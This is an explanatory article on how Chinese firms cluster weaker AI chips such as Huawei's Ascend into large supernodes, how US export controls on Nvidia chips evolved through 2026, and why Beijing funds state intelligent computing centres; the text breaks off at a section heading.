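# How China clusters weaker AI chips and builds state-run computing centres

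## AI chips, clusters and the export controls on China

American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. To build AI models without free access to these chips, Chinese firms have joined large numbers of weaker ones, many of them from the electronics company Huawei, into very large machines. The Chinese state also promotes and funds data centres for AI work, which are officially called intelligent computing centres. Officials also call a large one an intelligent computing cluster. Engineers and analysts disagree about how well these efforts make up for the missing chips, partly because figures that look alike measure different things.

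### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To produce text, a computer multiplies the input by those parameters and adds up the results, billions of times for each token (a word or part of a word). An AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do these multiplications at the same time. Chinese sources usually count AI chips in cards, and one card generally carries one chip package. A cluster is many such chips connected by a network so that they can work together on one job or divide many jobs among themselves.

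A chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as much as its arithmetic speed, the figure that manufacturers advertise. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the trade dispute in 2026, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, reads that memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second.

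A model with 70 billion parameters, each taking up two bytes, fills 140 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of an H200. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter once, which takes about 29 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would serve this user no faster. Operators can use much of this idle capacity by handling many users' requests in each pass through memory, though every conversation also takes up memory. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy.

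Running a finished model for users is called inference. Training, which produces the model, takes more computation. For each batch of text, the computer calculates the model's predictions, measures the error, works out how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all. In a common set-up, the chips must hold about 16 bytes per parameter, because they store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that comes to 1.1 terabytes, which fills the memory of eight H200s before any text goes in. Time is the bigger obstacle, because a single H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 500 years to train that model on 15 trillion tokens.

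Engineers split the work of training a model across many chips, usually in several ways at once. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from, and have the groups average their corrections after each step. They can put successive layers of the model on successive chips and pass results down the line. They can also divide each layer among several chips, but those chips must then exchange partial results at every layer, and a slow link holds up the whole group. This last method works well only over a very fast network, called a scale-up network. A slower scale-out network joins servers or groups to one another. Huawei has responded to the chip shortage with the supernode (or SuperPoD), an unusually large group of chips joined by a scale-up network.

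Inference is easier than training to split across separate groups of chips. A large model may still need several chips, but different users' requests are independent, so an operator can spread them over many small groups in different buildings. A large training run uses thousands of chips on a single job, and one failure or delay can stall the rest.

### Peak figures and useful work

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, and four bits can represent only 16 values. It also allows smaller circuits and reduces the data to be moved, so halving the bits roughly doubles the peak speed. The same H200 chip reaches about 990 trillion operations a second in FP16 and about 1,980 trillion in FP8.

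The usual unit for whole clusters is the EFLOPS, a billion billion operations a second. A cluster of a thousand H200s reaches about 1 EFLOPS in FP16 or 2 EFLOPS in FP8. Nvidia's data sheets also give figures for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros and which few training runs use. On that basis the same cluster reaches 4 EFLOPS in FP8. Comparing one vendor's FP4 figure with another's FP16 figure can introduce a fourfold error, apart from any difference in how well the machines work. Developers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference, so an FP4 peak is a poor guide to training performance.

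Peak speed is also a ceiling that no real job reaches. Chips wait for memory, for one another and for repairs. The standard measure of what remains is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic that goes into the training computation itself:

MFU ≈ (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × seconds × chips)

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the computer makes its prediction and about four more when it traces the error back. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, analysts count only the parameters used.

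Suppose a company trains a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²², operations. It uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion operations a second, and the run lasts five days, or 432,000 seconds. At peak, the cluster could have done about 1.73 × 10²³ operations in that time, so the MFU is about 35%. The peak in the formula has to match the number format used in the run. If the run used FP16 but the calculation used the chips' FP8 peak, the result would fall to about 17%.

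MFU matters for China's strategy because adding chips can lower it. A developer that replaces 1,000 strong chips with chips a third as fast needs 3,000 of them if MFU stays the same, but 4,000 if the larger network lowers MFU from 40% to 30%.

### US controls from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. In a later rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau repeated its concern that China could use such chips for military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. The controls covered powerful chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. They also covered many chips made outside the United States with American technology, software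 or tools. That last provision was important because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

Under the 2022 threshold, a chip needed an export licence only if it exceeded a set arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips, left their arithmetic speed largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

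In October 2023 the bureau closed that route. It dropped link speed as a test and restricted chips on either total performance or performance density (performance divided by chip area), according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the purpose was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones.

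The bureau's unit, total processing performance (TPP), also accounts for differences in number format. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 in either FP16 (990 × 16) or FP8 (1,980 × 8). Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to subject a data-centre chip to controls. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. Its peak arithmetic speed was less than a sixth of the H200's, but its memory bandwidth, which the rule did not limit, was 4 terabytes a second, not far below the H200's 4.8. Inference is often limited by the speed of reading memory,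 so the H20 was much better for it than its TPP indicated.

The next round of controls, in December 2024, covered memory. The bureau restricted HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). An HBM3 stack delivers roughly 800 gigabytes a second from little more than 100 square millimetres, several times the limit. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the restriction applies to the whole of China, not only to named companies. It directly affects Chinese chipmakers, who need HBM for their own processors.

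### Reversals in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reports.

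The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the permission into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would now judge applications case by case, where before they had presumed a refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The old limit that the H20 had slipped under was 2,400. The bureau attached conditions:

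- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The case against the sales is that each H200 that reaches a Chinese laboratory makes up for some of the computing power that earlier controls denied it. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

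### The position in late 2026

Beijing came to restrict the chips more tightly than Washington did. By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Chinese officials let few of the chips in. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cites earlier reporting that Chinese officials had told companies in the summer to expect limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing has separately barred foreign chips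 from data centres that receive state money.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited by AsiaOne, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The asking price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, a sign that buyers wanted more. Chinese companies are relying on quantity with Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

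Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at an assumed price of only $20,000 a chip, that is 120,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated 600,000 in the Hong Kong stockpile. Either the stockpile built up over several quarters and by several routes, or the estimate is too high.

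Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which works out at about 760 H200s. That is small by the standards of AI training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

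The H200 arrangement never covered Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), though traders in China offer Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each. A Chinese developer planning for 2027 can therefore count on some H200s, some weaker American cards, whatever computing power it can still rent abroad, and as many Chinese chips as the factories can produce.

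## Why Huawei says many weaker chips can work as one computer

Huawei concedes that its AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's. It argues that customers should compare whole machines, and that a company under sanctions can build a leading machine by connecting more chips and connecting them better. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones and that clusters could make up the difference. Three months later Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei had to design computers around the manufacturing processes available in China. The company began researching the links between chips in 2019, the year it came under US sanctions.

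"You use five chips? I can use ten," Xu said in an interview for TMTPOST's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025). He called this using "math to compensate for physics" and said Huawei did it out of necessity. Intel had once let Huawei use its technology for linking processors, but that permission ended too, and Huawei redesigned everything from the optical parts to the protocol.

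A model's arithmetic is easy to split among many chips, but the chips lose time waiting for one another's results. Wang Tao, Huawei's deputy chairman, said in a September 2026 keynote that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-card cluster of traditional servers (Yang, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Reducing that time takes better networks rather than faster arithmetic, and Huawei has spent three decades making telecoms equipment. Wang cited a Huawei simulation in which supernodes raised model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) 2.75-fold.

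### The limit of the eight-chip server

Most AI clusters consist of servers with eight chips each. Inside a server, the chips exchange data over a scale-up network, which gives each H200 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. For traffic to other servers, each chip typically has a link of 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes, in each direction. That makes 100 gigabytes a second in total, one-ninth of what the H200 has inside the server.

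For this reason engineers tend to keep the chips that share a single layer inside one server, and use the slower network for ways of splitting the work that need less traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, lists this limit first among the problems with conventional clusters. It is a bigger problem for Huawei than for Nvidia, because eight weaker chips provide less computing power.

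A supernode extends the scale-up network from eight chips to hundreds or thousands, so engineers can divide a layer among as many chips as they need. According to Xu, the products available when Huawei began designing its 2026 supernode provided only about a fifth of the necessary bandwidth between chips in different cabinets. Messages also took about 3 microseconds (millionths of a second) to arrive, which was 24% too slow. Huawei says its links take 2.1 microseconds.

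### A single set of memory addresses

A group of servers needs more than bandwidth to behave like one computer. In an ordinary cluster, a program cannot read another server's memory as it reads its own. It prepares a request and hands it to a network card, which sends it to the card in the other server. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) spares the main processors most of the copying, but software still has to program the card as a separate device.

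UnifiedBus, which Huawei calls Lingqu in Chinese, gives all the memory in a supernode a single set of addresses. A chip can read or write memory on another server with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own, and the address determines where the data go. AI chips, ordinary processors, storage and switches all use the same protocol, so the data need no translation. Any of them can also contact any other directly, whereas in older designs a central processor directs the traffic.

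*OpenURMA* (2026), an independent implementation of the protocol, explains how UnifiedBus limits the number of records needed in a large cluster. In RDMA, a record called a queue pair holds both a program's requests and the state of its connection to one partner. The number of queue pairs grows with the product of programs and partners, so 100 programs that each talk to 1,000 remote machines need 100,000. UnifiedBus keeps requests and connection state separate. Each program has one "jetty" through which it can reach any destination, and all programs share the connections, so the same example needs only 100 jetties and 1,000 connections. This saving matters more as clusters grow, because a network controller has little memory of its own.

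Shared addresses also let operators pool memory. While answering a user, a model stores intermediate results from the conversation so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. In many clusters, the operator has to send the user's next message back to the server that holds those results. In a supernode, the results can be stored in a common pool, and any free chip can fetch them.

Wang defined a supernode as several physical servers that are tightly linked by an efficient protocol, share memory addresses and function logically as "one computer". He said this definition was the consensus among Chinese industry, universities and research institutes. Xu uses "cluster" to mean multiple supernodes joined by a network and coordinated by software.

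The chips in Huawei's first supernode can address each other's memory as if they were one computer, but reading another chip's memory is at least eight times slower than reading their own. Each chip, an Ascend 910C, reads its own memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, while its links to other chips carry 784 gigabytes a second, or 392 in each direction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Programmers therefore still have to think about where they put data.

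### Copper, light and the number of cabinets

Because Huawei needs more chips than Nvidia for the same computing power, its supernodes fill more cabinets, and the distances between them are too long for copper cables. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at the speeds supernodes use, the signal fades within a few metres. Xu said copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Light in a glass fibre travels hundreds of metres with little loss, but each end of the fibre needs an optical module to convert electrical signals into light and back.

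Optical modules cost more than copper and break more often, and a supernode contains thousands of them. If a module fails on average once in a million hours, or 114 years, a machine with 5,400 of them has a failure about every eight days. Nvidia ran into this problem first. In 2022 it announced a system of 256 linked H100 chips but never mass-produced it, which TMTPOST blames on the cost, power consumption and unreliability of so many optical modules. Two years later Nvidia brought out the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with copper inside a single cabinet.

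Huawei expected optical links to fail and designed its system to route around the failures. Its hardware detects a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and switches to another path, too quickly for the software to detect the fault. Xu said that this and redesigned components made optical links 100 times more reliable and gave them a range of more than 200 metres. These are Huawei's own figures, but the company would have had trouble selling hundreds of these machines if the links had failed as often as Nvidia feared.

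Huawei has since tried to use fewer switches and fibres. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a Huawei design paper, proposes direct links between neighbouring chips, small switches within a group and large switches only between groups. A direct link needs no switch and can often be copper. But chips without a direct link depend on other chips or on a limited number of switches to pass on their data. The design therefore works best when most traffic is local, as it is in many training jobs but less so in models that send data all over the machine.

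### Why mixture-of-experts models gain most

Many of the largest recent models send data around in this way. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that became famous in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, because the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

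Such a model runs more efficiently when each chip holds few experts and the machine serves many users at once. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether one token needs them or 500 do. If each chip handles 100 users, a server of eight chips processes 800 tokens together in each layer, and each expert receives 25 of them on average. On 160 chips, each expert receives 500 tokens, but its parameters still need to be read only once. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 Ascend chips in this way. Each chip consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon), so there were enough dies, 320 in all, for each to hold a single expert per layer. The dies left over held copies of experts.

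Spreading the experts across many chips creates traffic between them. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and 58 of its layers have experts. If each number takes up one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back, a chip with 100 users has to send about 17 megabytes per layer, including the results it returns to other chips. Over a 400-gigabit link between ordinary servers, sending the data for all 58 layers would take about 20 milliseconds. A user who receives 20 tokens a second waits 50 milliseconds for each, so communication would take up two-fifths of that time. At the Ascend 910C's 392 gigabytes a second, the same traffic would take about 2.5 milliseconds.

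Good software can hide some of the delay. DeepSeek itself ran the model on Nvidia H800 servers with 400-gigabit links between them, and spread the experts over 144 chips in 18 servers. It split the work into two batches so that the chips could compute one while data for the other was in transit. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore run without a supernode, but a supernode leaves much less delay to hide. Huawei did not fully foresee this advantage. Zuo and colleagues write that their machine's initial design predates the widespread use of mixture-of-experts models.

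### CloudMatrix384

That machine went on sale in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix384 is the version that Huawei rents out through its cloud service. It has 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors, for a total of 384 AI chips and 192 ordinary processors. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches.

The machine has three separate networks:

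- The UnifiedBus network is the scale-up network. It connects every AI chip and every ordinary processor in the supernode.
- The RDMA network connects the AI chips to those in other supernodes. It runs over a form of Ethernet, so it works with existing equipment and software.
- The third network connects the supernode to the rest of the data centre. It carries management traffic, stored files and users' requests.

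Huawei kept the second and third networks separate so that the machine would fit into existing data centres, but it would like to merge them eventually.

The UnifiedBus network is used, for example, when a model's router assigns a token on a chip in one rack to an expert on a chip in another.

1. The sending die writes the token's numbers to an address in the memory of the die that holds the expert. No ordinary processor takes part.
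2. The data leave the die and reach the switch chips on the same server's board. There are seven of these, and each connects to its own separate section of the network.
3. Each board switch has 16 links upwards, one to every second-level switch chip in its section. It sends the data along one of them, as light in a fibre, to one of the four switch racks.
4. Each second-level switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. It forwards the data through the port that leads to the receiving server.
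5. A switch on that server's board delivers the data to the receiving die, which runs the expert on them. The result returns by the same kind of route.

Data sent to another server cross three switch chips, compared with one for a message between neighbouring chips on the same board. Zuo and colleagues report that the longer route adds less than a microsecond and reduces bandwidth by less than 3%. Even if all 58 layers of DeepSeek-R1 send every token to another server and back, the extra delay is at most about 0.12 milliseconds per token. The network also has enough links out of each server for all its chips to send data at full speed at once, which avoids the ninefold drop in bandwidth at the edge of an ordinary server.

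CloudMatrix384 has a peak of about 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Each Ascend 910C contributes about 780 trillion operations a second, less than a third of the roughly 2,500 trillion of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. With 384 chips, however, the machine has about two-thirds more peak computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip cabinet, though it needs more than five times as many chips and much more electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed with Huawei that its engineering advantage was in the system, and found that the system was ahead of Nvidia's by some measures. They also counted 14 optical modules for every chip, or nearly 5,400 in all.

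Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these supernodes for over 20 customers by September 2025. A year later Wang said the number had passed 1,000, but reports differ on which supernodes he was counting. Yang and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both apply the figure to supernodes with the 910C chip. Dong and Bai (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, apply it to Ascend supernodes of every generation, while Dong Jing (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, applies it only to the newer 950. The last is very unlikely, because Xu said on the same day that Huawei was still testing the main 950 supernodes. If all 1,000 were full-size 910C supernodes, they would contain 384,000 chips, but customers can also buy smaller configurations.

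### The Ascend 950 supernode

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions with different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes a second, and suits the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt and arithmetic is the main limit. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes a second and is better suited for training and for generating answers. Both reach 1 PFLOPS in FP8, about half the speed of an H200.

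The 950 has less raw computing power than the older 910C. Its total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, is 8,000, against about 12,000 for the 910C. It makes up some of the difference by computing directly in the FP8 and FP4 number formats, which the 910C cannot do. Its links carry 2 terabytes a second, about 2.5 times as much as the 910C's. This trade-off makes sense only if Huawei expects to sell the chip in large groups.

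In September 2025 Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a group of up to 8,192 chips with a peak of 8 EFLOPS in FP8, and promised it for the last quarter of 2026. It would fill 160 cabinets and take up 1,000 square metres of floor. Each chip cabinet holds 64 chips, according to Yicai's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026), so the full machine needs 128 of them, plus 32 cabinets of switches. The machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of that size, with 1,024 chips and a peak of 1 EFLOPS, according to Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026), in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*.

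The difference matters for the largest models. By the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 160 terabytes of memory before the model processes any text. If the 1,024-chip machine uses 950DT chips, it has about 147 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is slightly too little. The full machine would have 1,152 terabytes. Customers with the smaller version would have to spread such a model over several supernodes and send some traffic over the slower scale-out network, which the supernode is meant to avoid.

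Huawei's leaders also described the machine's progress differently. Wang said in September 2026 that 950 supernodes were already in large-scale commercial use. Xu told reporters the same day that supernodes with the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Both statements can be true if the machines in commercial use carry the 950PR, which Huawei released first and planned to sell in supernode servers as well as on single cards. In that case, the machines already in use are mainly for inference, and the training machines are still to come.

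Xu said that the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, Nvidia's system for late 2026, but the Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and the NVL144 fills one. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* compares them by space. Five Nvidia cabinets reach 18 EFLOPS in FP4, and Huawei's 160 reach 16. Xu's figure measures how much computing power sits on one scale-up network, which is important for a very large model. It doesn't measure performance per cabinet, where Nvidia is far ahead.

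### The Ascend 960 and near-packaged optics

In September 2026 Huawei launched the next machine, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD. It joins 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, each twice as fast as a 950, and has a peak of 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4. This peak matches the announced maximum of the Atlas 950 with half as many chips. The machine has about 1,000 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold six copies of the training data structures of a 10-trillion-parameter model.

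The main novelty is in the optical links. In most machines, the optical modules plug into the edge of the server, so the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach them. It weakens on the way, and the module uses extra power to restore it. Near-packaged optics (NPO) converts the signal to light within a few centimetres of the chip. Dong and Bai say this lowers power use and delay, and makes cabling and cooling easier. Huawei's version, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits a second per unit and has a built-in light source.

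The Atlas 960E uses 5,500 Hi-ONE units in place of standard 800-gigabit modules. Huawei's press release, reprinted in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), gives the number of modules replaced as 48,000, as do Yang and Dong Jing, while TechNode gives it as 40,000. The higher figure fits better with the Hi-ONE units' combined capacity of 39,600 terabits a second, since 48,000 standard modules would carry 38,400 and 40,000 would carry only 32,000. Huawei says that the change saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time that the machine runs without a fault. The longer running time is plausible because there are far fewer parts to fail, but the machine is not yet on sale, so no customer has been able to confirm it.

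Wang said the 960DT chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. Dong Jing reports that Huawei plans to sell an air-cooled supernode from the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one from the fourth. The Ascend 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029.

The chips are early, but the supernode is much smaller than the one Huawei first announced. In 2025 Xu described an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS in FP8. Huawei's 2026 press release does not mention that machine. The company may still build it, since the "E" suggests one model among several. But for both generations, the hardware it has presented is at most about a quarter of the announced maximum.

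| Supernode | Chips | Peak computing power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix384) | 384 | 0.3 EFLOPS in FP16 | On sale since March 2025 |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS in FP8 | 950DT version under test in September 2026 |
| Atlas 950, announced maximum | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | Sales planned for late 2027 |
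| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS in FP8 | Planned for late 2027 |

Huawei plans still larger systems for whole clusters, and says that two levels of switches can connect up to 512,000 of the new chips and a more elaborate layout can connect a million. Huawei (2025) also says that useful computing power grows in proportion to the size of the cluster. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) provides the theory behind these plans. It starts from a standard way of organising parallel work, in which all processors compute for a while, exchange results, wait for the slowest and then begin the next round. Huawei proposes to nest such rounds inside one another, from the chip package and the board up to the supernode and the data hall, so that nearby processors can exchange data more often than distant ones.

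The largest cluster of this kind that Huawei was deploying and testing in September 2026 had 256,000 cards. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, gave two reasons for that size. He expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and, by a cautious estimate, a single Chinese data-centre campus has enough power for about 200,000 cards.

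### Other Chinese supernodes, Nvidia and Google

Almost every large Chinese computer maker now has a supernode. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, the server maker Sugon showed parts of its Dawning 8000, a 100,000-card cluster. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first of that size from domestic suppliers. Lenovo also showed supernodes at the conference, and the telecoms company ZTE makes them too.

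Chinese supernode designs differ mainly in how far apart they place the chips. Sugon presented a supernode in late 2025 that packs 640 cards into one cabinet, and Alibaba's Panjiu design puts 128 in a cabinet. At such short distances the chips can connect largely without optical modules, but the dense cabinets are hard to power and cool, and it is difficult to extend the group beyond one cabinet. Huawei spreads its chips over more space, which adds the cost of optics. The Shanghai chip designer Biren has moved toward Huawei's approach with a near-packaged optical design for up to 1,024 cards in standard server cases.

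Linking many chips to work as one computer is also older than Huawei's products, and firms with good chips do it too. Google has for years used optical links to join thousands of its own AI chips, called TPUs, across many racks. One generation linked 4,096 of them, and the Ironwood generation of 2025 links up to 9,216. Each TPU connects to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and data for more distant chips pass through the ones in between. Xu called the Atlas 900 A3 the largest supernode in the world in September 2025, which is true only if Google's systems do not count as supernodes. Nvidia, which has the strongest chips on the market, joins 72 of them in a cabinet and has announced larger groups for 2027.

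Companies with unrestricted access to advanced manufacturing also build tightly linked machines, which supports Huawei's claim that communication holds back large models. But these competitors can improve their networks too, and they start with better chips. In the long run, Huawei therefore has to compensate by using more chips, as in the example of ten against five. Yet Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Huawei trails Nvidia in both the number of chips it produces and the performance of each. Xu acknowledged to reporters in September 2026 that Huawei could not meet demand even within China. He said the use of its chips for training would depend more on how many it could supply than on persuading model developers.

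## Why Beijing builds state-run intelligent computing clusters

Chinese officials want AI computing power to become a public utility that factories, universities and start-ups can use without owning chips. They influence where the largest data centres are built, help finance many of them, and are connecting them in a national network. Private companies own and operate much of the capacity, so only part of the system is state-run.

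### The official case

Officials usually compare computing power with electricity. Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, says computing power should be as convenient to use as electricity, according to Xinhua. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials and engineers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 compared using computing power to flipping a light switch.

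Demand has grown quickly, with AI models in China handling more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier. But regions had mostly built computing centres for themselves, to different standards, and Xinhua calls the result "computing islands". Pooling saves chips when users are busy at different times. Suppose two cities each need 1,000 cards at their own busiest hour and 400 at the other's. Sharing would reduce the number they have to buy from 2,000 to 1,400.

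This saving matters more to a country that cannot freely buy chips. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, describes the national network as partly a response to US export controls. The network would let developers combine different kinds of chips, including stockpiled American ones. The report quotes Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who complained that Chinese companies rushing to build their own models had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

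Land and electricity are cheaper in China's west and north, but most customers are in the east. In Inner Mongolia, renewable power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year. Data from there reach Beijing in 5 milliseconds or less, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The low costs attract private companies too. By the middle of 2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia and invested a total of more than 200 billion yuan.

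The government also wants the construction work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning agency, expects more than 7 trillion yuan of investment in 2026 across computing, five other kinds of infrastructure and related fields. The *Economic Information Daily*, a Xinhua newspaper, says the computing network will create on the order of a million jobs. This is a weaker argument for any particular centre, because construction creates jobs whether or not anyone uses the chips afterwards.

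State orders also bring Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise win. Guo (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, explains in the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* why companies hesitate to buy Chinese chips. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a model to another chip takes time, money and skilled staff, and may still fail. Lesser-known chipmakers have few software tools to help with the move, and without customers they have little money or feedback to improve them. A state-funded buyer that is not allowed to choose Nvidia can provide both, though the chipmaker still has to produce software that people want to use.

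### How the national computing network works

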